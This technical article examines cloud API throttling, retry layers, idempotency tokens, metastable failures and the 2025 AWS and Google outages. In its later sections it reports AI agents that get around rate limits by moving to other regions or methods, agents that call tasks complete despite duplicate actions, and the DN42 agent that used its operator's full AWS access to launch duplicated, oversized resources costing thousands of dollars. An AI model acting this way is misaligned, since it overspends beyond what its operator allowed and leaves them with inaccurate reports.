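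Adaptive retry mode can also delay cleanup because all requests from one client share a rate limit. If a program launches and terminates machines through the same adaptive client, its terminations will slow down after EC2 throttles its launches, even though EC2 counts the two separately. A cleanup script with its own client avoids this.

A bug in the Java SDK's first version of adaptive mode kept the client from delaying first attempts after throttling. Version 2.26.0 fixed this for programs that choose the mode through a configuration setting. Programs that select the original mode by name in their code keep the old behavior.

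### Azure's and Google's client libraries

Azure's client libraries wait as long as the Retry-After header specifies before retrying. By default, the core library for Python has long allowed ten retries and the core library for .NET three. On a subscription that no other program is using, one retry after that wait is normally enough. A retrying script on Azure therefore behaves much like a persistent one and, even without an error handler, can keep creating 500 machines per minute.

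Some AWS services send an AWS-specific header, x-amz-retry-after, which gives the wait before retrying in milliseconds. The SDK follows it within limits, adding at most five seconds to the wait it would have chosen itself. A new AWS SDK for Python, still in preview, ignores the standard Retry-After header, according to its AWS guide (also titled *Retries*).

Google's libraries have traditionally been less likely to retry requests that create resources. Its general Python library for Google APIs doesn't retry any request unless the programmer enables retries. When they are enabled, the library checks the reason in a 403 response and retries after "rateLimitExceeded", but not after an ordinary permission error. The newer Python library for Compute Engine retries some read requests by default, but not requests to create a machine.

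A simple script written with either library is therefore an exiting script on Compute Engine. Creating one machine uses 6 units of the write quota, so with the illustrative quota of 600 units per minute, a script fast enough to use up the quota would create 100 machines in its first window and exit at the next request. Retrying on AWS's schedule would seldom prevent this, because a script that uses up the quota in the first ten seconds of a window has to wait another fifty. A persistent script would get past the limit because it keeps calling until the next window starts.

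### What backoff and jitter protect

Exponential backoff comes from networks in which many computers share one channel. In Ethernet, which Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs described in 1976, two computers that transmit at the same moment corrupt each other's messages. Each then waits a random time and tries again, and the range of possible waits grows with every further collision. The waits must be random because two computers that waited equally long would collide again.

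If 1,000 clients of a cloud service all receive an error at the same moment and retry exactly one second later, the service gets 1,000 requests at once and may refuse most of them again. AWS multiplies the whole wait by a random number between 0 and 1, a method called full jitter, which would spread those first retries evenly over the second.

Both techniques protect the service and its other customers. They work well when excess demand is temporary, because each client has a limited amount to do and then stops. Spreading the requests over a longer time then lets everyone through. A runaway loop always has another request to send, so spreading its requests out does not reduce their number.

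The backoff also resets with every call. The SDK calculates the wait from the number of retries within the current request, so after a success or a final error, the next request's backoff starts at one second again. A script that EC2 has refused thousands of times waits no longer than one refused for the first time. To slow such a script down over time, the programmer would have to count failures across calls in the outer loop, which the SDK does not control.

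## Provisioning tools, controllers and agents that keep trying

The outer loop is often a ready-made program, such as a provisioning tool, a controller that runs continuously, or an AI agent. Each has its own rules for handling errors from the SDK, and those rules largely determine whether a throttled loop stops.

### Terraform and CloudFormation

HashiCorp's Terraform tool reads a description of the resources a customer wants and creates any that are missing. It uses a separate plug-in, called a provider, for each cloud. The AWS provider sends requests through AWS's SDK for the Go programming language.

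The SDK normally makes three attempts, but the provider raises the limit to 25 retries. HashiCorp's *Retries and Waiters*, a guide for the provider's developers, estimates that the waits add up to about an hour. HashiCorp calls the 25-retry default very high and traces it to an early version of Terraform. The provider retries throttling errors up to 25 times, but it stops after 10 retries, or about 30 seconds, for some network errors that retrying seldom fixes.

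EC2 adds 7,200 tokens an hour to the bucket for launch requests, so a throttled launch in Terraform fails only if other programs in the account keep taking nearly all of them.

Since version 5.42.0, the provider has also run without a retry budget by default. ewbankkit (2024), a contributor to the project, announced the change in March 2024. The limit of 25 retries still applies, and a customer can restore the budget by setting its capacity.

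Some operations have a second retry loop around the SDK's own. AWS can take a while to spread a change through its systems, so a request that depends on a new permission may fail at first. HashiCorp tells developers to repeat such requests for about two minutes, or five at most. In its sample code, the provider sends the request once more after that time is up.

Terraform does stop, because it creates only what the description contains and keeps a record of what it has created. The risk is a mistake in the description, such as 2,000 machines instead of 20. Terraform has long worked on ten resources at a time by default, so if each machine takes 20 seconds to start, it launches one every two seconds. That is a quarter of EC2's refill rate, so EC2 never refuses a request, and all 2,000 machines are running after 67 minutes. Terraform shows the planned number and asks for confirmation first,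 unless the operator has turned that step off.

Terraform's Azure and Google Cloud providers have long allowed, by default, 45 minutes to create a Linux machine on Azure and 20 minutes to create a machine on Compute Engine. Both clouds restore a loop's request allowance within about a minute, so the allowance can refill many times before either time limit is reached.

CloudFormation, AWS's own tool of this kind, creates the resources in a template as a unit called a stack. It retries when another AWS service throttles it. If it still can't create a resource, it marks the stack as failed and by default rolls the stack back, deleting the machines it has already created. Throttling that outlasts CloudFormation's retries can therefore undo a mistaken launch, whereas Terraform leaves the machines from a failed run in place.

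### Controllers that never finish

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers on a cluster of machines. Much of it consists of reconciliation loops, which compare the desired state with the actual state, act to reduce the difference, and repeat. The ten-line script is a small example, but it's supposed to exit when it finds twenty machines. A controller keeps running even then, because a machine might fail a minute later.

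A refusal doesn't end a reconciliation loop, because the desired and actual states still differ on the next pass. The standard Go library for writing Kubernetes controllers has long waited 5 milliseconds after the first failure on an item, then doubled the wait after each further failure, up to about 17 minutes. It sets no maximum number of attempts, so at the longest wait a controller retries a failing item about 86 times a day for as long as it runs.

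Azure Service Operator, which manages Azure resources in this way, now waits 60 minutes between checks by default. Microsoft says some customers have set the interval as high as 24 hours. It advises customers who still run into throttling to lengthen the interval or divide their resources among several subscriptions. Dividing them also raises the limit for a faulty controller, as with separate AWS accounts.

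Autoscalers are controllers that add machines when containers have nowhere to run. Two common ones are Karpenter and Cluster Autoscaler, and both limit how often they act:

- Cluster Autoscaler has long checked for waiting containers every ten seconds. It responds by enlarging a group of machines, such as an AWS Auto Scaling group.
- Karpenter collects waiting containers for up to ten seconds by default and then works out which machines would fit all of them.

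This pacing reduces the number of requests, but a single request can still add many machines.

Suppose a faulty image prevents new machines from joining the cluster. The containers keep waiting, so Cluster Autoscaler still detects a shortage. By default, it deletes the new machines after 15 minutes, then waits five minutes before adding more to the group. After further failures, that wait grows to as much as 30 minutes. Unlike the SDK's backoff, the longer wait carries over from one launch to the next.

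Even at its slowest, this loop starts a new round every 45 minutes, or 32 times a day. If each round adds 100 machines, Cluster Autoscaler creates 3,200 a day but never has more than about 100 at once. That rate is far too low for EC2 to throttle.

AWS's *Programmatic access to Amazon EC2* warns that deleted machines still count toward a customer's resource quota for a while, so a program that rapidly launches and deletes machines can reach the quota unexpectedly.

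### Retry bugs

A tool that is supposed to give up may keep retrying because of a bug. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, examined 70 retry bugs in large open-source Java systems such as Hadoop, Kafka and Elasticsearch. Developers had confirmed all of the bugs and had either fixed them or prepared a fix.

| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Retrying the wrong errors, or failing to retry the right ones | 25 |
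| A faulty limit on the number or duration of retries, usually no limit at all | 13 |
| No delay between retries | 10 |
| Mistakes in carrying out the retry, such as failing to clear up a half-finished attempt | 22 |

With some of these bugs, a provisioning tool would keep launching machines after the operator had told it to stop. When a user canceled an analytics job, Elasticsearch treated the cancellation as a temporary error and kept trying indefinitely to save the results. Hive, a data-processing system, put canceled tasks back in the queue.

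HDFS, Hadoop's storage system, let users set a maximum number of attempts. It stopped retrying only when the count equaled that number, so with a negative setting it never stopped. In the database HBase, a procedure retried without delay and blocked other work. Restarting HBase didn't help, because the procedure resumed afterward.

Ordinary testing rarely catches such bugs. In the systems that Stoica and colleagues examined, close to 10 percent of the automated tests ran code that could retry, but the errors that trigger a retry almost never occurred. The researchers built a tool that inserts these errors into existing tests and searches the source code, partly with GPT-4. It reported 191 problems in eight applications, and they judged 109 to be real bugs. The tests alone exposed 20 cases of unlimited retries, some after the tool had inserted the same error 100 times.

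Aggressive retry settings are also common in smaller projects. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, searched 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry configurations in 23 of them. Of the 73 configurations that stated a maximum, 32 allowed more than five retries. Thirty-five of the 113 retried without any delay, and only one used jitter. These shares are rough because one project supplied 23 of the configurations and the search missed many others. When the researchers checked 30 of the projects where the search had found nothing, ten contained retry code.

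### How retries multiply

When one program runs another, the outer program counts everything the inner one does as a single attempt. Suppose an agent runs a deployment script up to three times, the script calls the SDK up to three times, and the SDK makes three attempts per call. If every attempt fails, one intended launch produces

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

A deployment pipeline that runs Terraform up to three times, with 26 attempts per run, can send 78 requests for one machine.

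These totals are worst cases. If each request fails with the same probability *p*, regardless of the others, the expected number of requests with three layers of three attempts is

(1 − *p*²⁷)/(1 − *p*).

| Share of requests refused | SDK alone, three attempts | Three layers of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 requests | 1.4 requests |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 23.8 |
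| 100% | 3 | 27 |

Extra retry layers matter when almost no request can succeed, for example when a resource quota is full and some layer retries anyway. They make little difference when refusals are occasional, because one of the SDK's own attempts usually succeeds.

Under EC2's launch throttle, the extra layers mainly make a launch more likely to succeed eventually. The 27 attempts come from nine SDK calls, each of which waits 1.5 seconds on average. During those 13.5 seconds, EC2 adds about 27 tokens to the request bucket, so all 27 attempts are likely to fail only if other programs take the tokens first.

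Mehan and Saluja study a related case, in which each layer is a separate service that can itself fail. Their formula multiplies the extra load from each service. If three services in a row each allow three retries and half of all requests fail, the last service could receive up to 6.6 times its normal load.

In simulations of a chain of five services where 60 percent of requests failed at the last three, load peaked at 1.34 times normal. The formula allowed for 10.3 times, but the peak was lower mostly because full queues turned requests away. Retries still reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4 percent to 41.5 percent, because they took queue space from new requests.

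### Repeats that launch more machines

A throttled request launches nothing, so 26 refusals and one success still produce a single machine. A timeout is riskier because EC2 may have launched the machines even though the response was lost. Repeating the request can then launch a second set.

An idempotency token, which AWS calls a client token, prevents this. The client attaches the token, a string of up to 64 characters, to a request. If EC2 receives the same token again with the same parameters, it reports success without launching more machines. If the parameters differ, EC2 can return an error. AWS supports client tokens for RunInstances, CreateFleet and many other requests. Reusing a token in another region launches a new set of machines, and so, in some cases, does reusing it in another Availability Zone (a separate part of the same region).

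The token protects only repeats that carry it. Some SDKs generate one for each call when the program doesn't supply one, and the SDK's own retries then reuse it. An outer loop that calls the SDK again gets a new token. Suppose a script needs ten machines and sends one RunInstances request for all ten, but the network keeps losing EC2's responses:

| Step | Token | Machines running |
|---|---|---|
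| The SDK sends the request, EC2 launches the machines, and the response is lost | A | 10 |
| The SDK retries twice, and both responses are lost | A | 10 |
| The SDK returns an error, and the script calls it again | B | 20 |
| The SDK loses all three responses again, and the script fails | B | 20 |
| The deployment pipeline runs the script again, and a response finally arrives | C | 30 |

EC2 handled every token correctly, but the script and the pipeline each turned a retry into a new request. The script's list now has ten machines, and the other twenty are running but missing from it.

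To avoid this, a programmer can base each token on the task:

```python
import cloud
for number in range(1, 21):
    cloud.launch_machine(image="worker-image", size="small",
                         token="july-report-worker-" + str(number))
```

This script launches at most twenty machines in a region, however often it runs, as long as the cloud still recognizes the tokens. Fixed machine names give similar protection on Azure. Tokens don't protect against a runaway loop that generates a random one on each pass, because EC2 treats each launch as a new request.

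Checking for existing machines before repeating a launch is less reliable. AWS warns that EC2 may not list a new machine immediately, so a program that checks too soon can find too few and launch more than it needs.

Automatic retries are safest when the error guarantees that the service did nothing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with AI agents and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The sandbox introduced faults such as timeouts, server errors and throttling across 25,930 runs.

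In an experiment with four models, Li added a layer that automatically retried timeouts, throttling errors and all server errors, much as an SDK does. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. A layer that retried only statuses 429 and 503 changed the result by at most one percentage point for any model. In this sandbox, both statuses always meant that the service had not acted.

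When every service accepted idempotency tokens, the agents attached them in 98 percent of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original token produced a duplicate. In two other cases an agent changed the token, for example by adding "-retry1", and both times the action happened twice.

Weaker models can also pick the wrong token. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a request that had timed out, its valid token and a second token that wouldn't prevent a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the valid token in 10 of 40 cases when the second was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time.

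An agent may not tell its operator about duplicates. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the runs that produced a duplicate. In a cloud account, the extra machines would keep running until someone noticed them in the machine list or on the bill.

### How AI agents respond to throttling

An AI agent is usually the outermost layer, so it may see a throttling error only after the SDK and the provisioning tool have both stopped retrying. It can then wait, repeat the request, try another method or stop.

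Waiting costs a runaway agent very little, because it can use the tokens that collect in the meantime in a single batch request.

An agent that tries another method can be worse than a simple script that keeps sending the same request, because the agent may get around the throttle. After reading "Request limit exceeded", it might move to another region, or enlarge an Auto Scaling group instead of calling RunInstances. Either would be sensible if the agent legitimately needed the machines.

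The wording of the error has a large effect on what agents do. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five GPT models in 24 scenarios in which a tool returned a rate-limit error. The researchers changed only the advice in the message:

| Advice in the error | Agent recovered | Agent ended without recovering | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
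| "Wait before retrying." | 6% | 94% | 0.37 |
| Wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% | 12% | 1.42 |

The first message stopped nearly all the agents, and the second got most of them past the limit. The study counts stopping as a failure, which is reasonable when the task is legitimate. But it would be better for a runaway agent to stop, and an error message that helps ordinary agents recover could also help a faulty one continue.

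Some agents built on older models also abandoned tasks after a rate-limit error in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), which tested them on work such as booking flights and processing orders. The agents completed 93.75 percent of tasks when rate limits were the only fault and 98.75 percent when timeouts were, a difference of only four runs out of the 80 for each fault. The main model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the result may not apply to current agents.

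Li tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When an error, such as throttling, clearly meant the service had not acted, agents duplicated an action in only 0.4 percent of runs. This suggests that agents can repeat a throttled request without doing the work twice. We can't tell from this result whether an agent would notice that it had already launched too many machines.

The software around a model may also handle an error before the model sees it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested the programs that AI search services use to fetch web pages. The test server returned errors with a Retry-After header of ten seconds, and none of the programs waited as instructed. OpenAI's program retried too early after status 503 and did not retry after 429, while Anthropic's did not retry after either. These programs only read web pages, so the same companies' agents may behave differently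 when they manage machines.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out more careful rules for how a harness, the software that runs an agent, should respond when the AI model's provider rate-limits the agent. If the wait is a minute or less, the harness waits and retries a limited number of times. If it is longer, the harness switches to another model or stops, and tells the user when to try again. A harness that applied the same rules to cloud requests would still get past EC2's launch throttle, because the request bucket refills in less than three seconds.

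There is little published evidence on how agents behave when a cloud provider throttles their machine launches. Gupta and Li's tasks had a definite end, such as one booking or one deployment, so an agent that got past the throttle soon finished. A runaway agent would instead go on to its next launch. To test that case, researchers would need to give an agent a faulty count of its machines, as in the ten-line script, and record how many it launched after the first refusal.

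## What a throttled loop does to the rest of the account and to the provider

A runaway loop that keeps sending requests to a throttled API competes with every other program that uses the same allowance. On EC2, that includes every program in the account that sends the same type of request in the same region.

### How a loop starves other programs

Suppose the persistent script sends ten launch requests per second, of which EC2 accepts two. An autoscaler in the same account needs one more machine for a busy website. A launch request it sends at a random moment has at most about a 20 percent chance of being accepted. The SDK makes three attempts, and all three fail at least half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the script had fifty parallel workers and sent 500 requests per second, nearly 99 percent of the autoscaler's launches would fail even with three attempts.

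Even a slow loop can cause other programs in the account to be throttled. At 100 launches per minute, the ten-line script stays below EC2's refill rate of 120 per minute but leaves only 20 for everything else in the account, so the first throttling error may appear in the log of a program that is working correctly.

Services that AWS runs for its customers can fail for the same reason. According to AWS's *Throttling errors with an Amazon EMR cluster*, a cluster of machines that EMR sets up for data processing may fail to start because EC2 has throttled the account. AWS's *Handle Amazon ECS throttling issues* warns that a large container deployment can exceed the limit on requests for network interfaces, because ECS requests one from EC2 for many of the tasks it starts. AWS says that such calls may share limits with the account's other traffic. The exemption for requests that AWS services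 make on a customer's behalf therefore seems incomplete.

New machines also send requests. In a Kubernetes cluster on AWS, each machine starts with one IP address, and a network plug-in requests more from EC2 for its containers. AWS warns that EC2 may throttle these requests when a cluster grows quickly, which can use up the pool of addresses. The request that assigns addresses has a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 5 per second. If a loop adds 1,000 machines at once and each sends one such request, the last one gets through after three minutes. A healthy machine that needs an address during that time has to compete with the new machines for tokens.

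Most throttling is harmless, though. Broadcom's *AWS API Rate Throttling log entries*, a support article for users of its CloudHealth software, says that a long list of throttling events usually amounts to one or two per hour for a given API, region and account. SDK retries can easily handle that many.

### Monitoring tools and the describe limit

A program can also cause other programs to be throttled without creating any resources. New Relic sells software that monitors a customer's cloud resources by querying AWS at regular intervals. New Relic's *Rate limit alerts from Amazon* says these queries can trigger AWS's rate limits and suggests disconnecting the integration responsible. AWS's *How can I resolve API throttling or "Rate Exceeded" errors* (2019) names New Relic and a competitor, Datadog, as possible sources of unnecessary calls to Elastic Beanstalk, its service for running web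 applications.

Azure customers have the same problem. Microsoft says that programs reading performance metrics through Resource Manager are a common cause of throttling for a whole subscription. A sample error in Microsoft's *429 Too Many Requests errors* shows 2,208 requests for scale-set information in 15 minutes, when Azure allowed 1,800. The article, which is about Kubernetes clusters, warns that any combination of clusters in a subscription can cause throttling in one of them.

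Exhausted read limits can prevent a cleanup. Microsoft describes an error in which Azure rejects a customer's request to delete a Kubernetes cluster because the subscription has made too many read requests. Azure counts deletions separately, but deleting a cluster evidently involves reads as well. A monitoring program that polls too often could therefore stop an operator from deleting the machines a loop created.

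These are troubleshooting guides, so they show that vendors know the problem but not how often it happens. Their main remedy is to send fewer requests. Netflix built Edda, a program that keeps a copy of information about AWS resources for other programs to query. Matthew Johnson of Netflix, replying to Kaushal (2019) in *Edda replaced by something else*, wrote that Edda is meant to help with AWS throttling, as long as most of a company's other programs query it instead of AWS.

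An operator has to look beyond the program reporting errors to find the one responsible. AWS suggests using CloudTrail, its log of API requests, to rank an account's most frequent calls and find which resources receive the most throttling errors. Azure's diagnostics can group throttled requests by user agent, the name a client program sends with its requests.

### Whose requests a launch loop blocks

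The effect on other programs depends on which requests the provider counts together.

| Provider | Other programs' launches | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS EC2 | Compete with the loop across the account in that region | Separate allowance |
| Azure | Separate allowance for each principal at Resource Manager, but shared across the subscription and region at Compute | Separate allowance |
| Google Compute Engine | Compete with the loop across the project in that region | Compete with the loop |

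Microsoft's general page on throttling says that resource providers also count requests by principal, but Microsoft's Kubernetes article says that most Azure API limits apply to a subscription and region as a whole. The published Compute limits match the Kubernetes article's description.

As with a separate Google Cloud project, a separate AWS account or Azure subscription keeps a loop from slowing a customer's other programs.

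### Deleting 5,000 unwanted machines

An operator who has stopped a loop on EC2 and wants to delete the 5,000 machines it launched can delete 1,000 in an initial burst. The remaining 4,000 take 200 seconds at 20 per second, provided each request covers at least ten machines. With smaller batches, the request bucket slows the script down.

| Machines per delete request | Time to delete 5,000 |
|---|---|
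| 1 | 16 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| 10 or more | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

Other programs can lengthen these times. If an autoscaler in the same account deletes five machines per second, the script gets only 15 tokens per second and needs about 267 seconds. If the loop is still running and launches two machines per second, the script needs about 222 seconds to catch up.

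The delay keeps 4,000 machines running for an average of 100 seconds longer, or 111 machine-hours in total. That costs about $11 for small machines at the illustrative price of $0.10 an hour, but about $5,600 for large machines at $50 an hour. Working out which machines to delete may take longer than the delay itself. The ten-line script doesn't tag its machines, so the operator has to identify them in some other way, such as by launch time or by the principal that launched them.

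EC2 deletes machines just as quickly when the deletion is a mistake, so a cleanup script with the wrong filter could delete 1,000 production machines almost immediately and 2,200 within a minute. Replacing them takes much longer because the launch bucket refills at only 2 tokens per second. A customer who mistakenly deletes 5,000 machines in 200 seconds needs at least 33 minutes to launch replacements. The new machines also lack any data stored only on the old ones.

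### Retry storms and metastable failure

A single account's loop is unlikely to overload EC2, because the throttle refuses most of its excess requests before EC2 does the work of launching a machine. A fault in the provider's systems is more dangerous, since it can cause many customers' programs to retry at once. In a retry storm, these retries keep a service overloaded after the fault has gone. This is a form of metastable failure, in which a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself.

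*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated retry storm. The server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend a request every four steps until they get an answer. The server recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even though demand has returned to 30.

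A request that joins a queue of 140 waits about four steps, which is just long enough for the client to send a second copy.

| Requests in the queue | Wait in steps | Copies of each request | Requests arriving per step | Change in the queue per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 140 | Under 4 | 1 | 30 | Shrinks by 5 |
| 140 to 280 | 4 to 8 | 2 | 60 | Grows by 25 |
| 280 to 420 | 8 to 12 | 3 | 90 | Grows by 55 |

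These values are approximate, but they show why the size of the surge matters. Below about 140 waiting requests, the server's spare capacity clears the queue. Above that, each request arrives at least twice, and clients send more copies as the queue grows. The server then spends much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that exponential backoff removed the failure in their simulation. They preferred having the server handle original requests before retries, which also removed the failure but without the delays that backoff adds. However, this would favor a runaway loop, which sends a new request on each pass, over a legitimate program that was retrying.

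There is good evidence that these failures happen outside simulations. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including one at Twitter, which they described from the inside. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. They also concluded that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade.

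Engineers' mistakes and latent bugs accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers that Huang and colleagues identified, and about 35 percent of incidents involved surges in load. Incidents with a reported duration most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55 percent of cases, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by throttling or dropping requests.

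The researchers had to judge from incomplete reports whether a failure was metastable, and companies mostly publish reports on severe outages. The figures therefore don't show how common metastable failures are overall. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them rare but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, likewise says retries, load balancing and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds.

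To save money, companies often run systems in a state where a metastable failure is possible. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache answers 90 percent of requests, the company can serve 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle. Brooker (2021), in a blog post on earlier research by Nathan Bronson and colleagues, reports that they consider the feedback loop, not the trigger, to be the root cause, since many triggers can start the same loop.

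The provider's own machines can cause the overload too. In an earlier outage of EBS, AWS's disk service, many disks lost contact with their copies and searched the cluster for space to make new ones, which AWS called a "re-mirroring storm". About 13 percent of the disks in the affected Availability Zone became stuck, and the cluster could no longer handle requests to create disks. The control plane had a long timeout for these requests, so the problem spread there too.

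### AWS's October 2025 outage

EC2 had a similar collapse on October 20, 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. A bug in the software that manages DynamoDB's network addresses deleted the service's address for the whole region, so programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB there.

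EC2 manages its physical servers with a system called DropletWorkflow Manager, which has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during its outage. EC2 can't launch machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the manager had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

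| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, October 19 | DynamoDB becomes unreachable |
| 2:25 AM, October 20 | AWS restores DynamoDB's address, but EC2 launches still fail |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers throttle incoming work and begin restarting parts of the lease manager |
| 5:28 AM | All servers have leases and some launches succeed |
| 6:21 AM | A backlog of network updates leaves new machines without proper connections |
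| 10:36 AM | Network updates return to normal speed |
| 11:23 AM | Engineers begin to relax the throttles |
| 1:50 PM | EC2 is back to normal |

The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, but EC2 took another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover fully. Engineers had no established procedure for this collapse. The restarts cleared the queues, and the throttle kept new requests from refilling them. Machines already running were not affected.

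Customers received "request limit exceeded" errors while the throttle was in place. It would have slowed any runaway loop in the region that morning, but it also slowed customers who urgently needed new machines. In another outage, AWS introduced an emergency throttle that it later described as "too aggressive". EC2 still handled most requests to launch and delete machines, but it refused many customers' describe requests at a high rate, so they had trouble seeing what resources they had.

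During the October outage, automation also removed machines faster than EC2 could replace them. AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic among machines, tested new machines before their network connections were ready. Health checks alternated between failing and succeeding, and the load balancers repeatedly took healthy machines out of service. Machines used by Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, were also terminated because of failed checks. With EC2 launches still impaired, Lambda didn't regain enough capacity until 11:27 AM. AWS said afterward that it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks make it move traffic away from an Availability Zone.

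AWS also planned to make its throttle on EC2's network updates depend on the length of the waiting queue. A fixed token bucket refills at the same rate whether the system it protects is idle or hours behind. A queue-based throttle would respond to an overload earlier, but it would not slow a runaway loop while EC2 was healthy.

### Google Cloud's June 2025 outage

In June 2025, the software that enforces Google Cloud's API limits caused an outage. This software, Service Control, checks API requests and reads quotas and other policies from a database in each region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company that uses Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full incident report.

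On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. The code didn't handle errors properly, but it caused no trouble at first because no policy used it. On June 12, at about 10:45 AM Pacific time, a policy with blank fields was added and spread to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted and crashed again. With Service Control down, Google's APIs returned 503 errors to customers around the world.

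Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning off the faulty check within 40 minutes. Most regions then began to recover, but in the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from. Google said the copies lacked randomized exponential backoff. Engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted and send some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Some other Google products took longer, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the effects lasted until after 6 PM.

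TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which reproduces Google's preliminary statement, says Google recovered by letting requests bypass the faulty check. In its full report, Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it can still serve API requests when one of its checks fails.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if the system accepts requests when the check isn't working, and fails closed if the system refuses them. During the June outage, Service Control in effect failed closed, because customers' requests could not get past it. Google's planned redesign would make it fail open.

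Failing open makes sense for availability. Most customers usually stay within their limits, so skipping a quota check for an hour changes little for them, but refusing all their requests can stop their work. The provider risks some overload, but in June 2025 the broken check probably did far more harm than skipping quota checks would have.

Containment depends on what happens to the few programs that exceed their limits. With the illustrative Compute Engine quota of 600 units per minute, a loop can create about 4,000 machines in 40 minutes. Without the rate quota, a parallel script running at ten machines per second could create 24,000 in the same time. Google doesn't specify in its report which checks will fail open. If the resource quota were among them, only Google's supply of hardware would limit the number of machines.

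Losing these limits is also particularly bad during an outage, because lost responses can lead programs to repeat launches that succeeded, and operators may not be able to see the duplicates. In June 2025, some customers' monitoring failed because it ran on Google Cloud. Google's own status page was down too, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

Failing closed has a drawback even for containment. If the control plane refuses every request, a loop can't create more machines, but the operator can't delete the existing ones, which keep running at the customer's expense. A check designed for containment would therefore refuse requests to create resources but accept requests to delete them.

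The check also needs a reliable way to detect failures. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass a system that supplies account information if that system stopped responding properly. During the October outage, the system kept responding but returned invalid data. The bypass didn't work as intended, and customers could not open or update support cases for almost three hours. A check that fails closed can still wrongly allow new machines if it treats an invalid response as approval, so it has to refuse them unless it receives a valid approval.

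## Recorded runaway loops compared with the limits

In the best-documented case of an AI agent running up a bill for unwanted machines, the agent probably launched them at a rate far below EC2's limit. Other recorded loops were faster, but launch throttles don't apply to most of the requests they made. Incident reports rarely give the number of launch requests, so several of these comparisons rely on estimates.

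### The DN42 agent

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practice using the technology that connects internet providers to each other. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an AI agent's attempt to join the network.

On May 9, 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. The writer claimed to be a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. The agent asked an administrator to register it, because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

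DN42's members told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the issue. In the chat channel, some guessed that an "index" meant a port scan, which checks what services respond at each address. Port scans are fairly common on DN42, and many members don't object to them. One member said that an agent like this still needs a person watching it.

The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, it planned to scan DN42 at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. For this it chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 vCPUs and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, plus load balancers and Lambda functions. DN42 is a small network, and people who discussed the case estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have scanned it.

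The agent put these resources in a CloudFormation template and deployed it repeatedly, which created duplicate sets of machines. CloudFormation does not allow two stacks with the same name in one account and region, so the agent probably gave each copy a new name or used another region. A fixed stack name would have limited the agent to one set per region, much as a fixed machine name does on Azure.

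After about a day, the operator saw the charges on their card and stopped the agent. An email to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator concluded that the next attempt would need a better agent. DN42 banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part.

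Kelly, writing on the software company Waxell's blog, points out that all of this comes from Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. Neither source includes the number of deployments, so the launch rate has to be estimated from the bill.

### The DN42 agent's launch rate

An m8g.12xlarge costs about $2.15 an hour at AWS's US list price. Running the five machines for 24 hours would cost about $258, or 4 percent of the bill. If the whole bill was for machines, it covered about 3,030 machine-hours, enough to run 25 copies of the original set all day.

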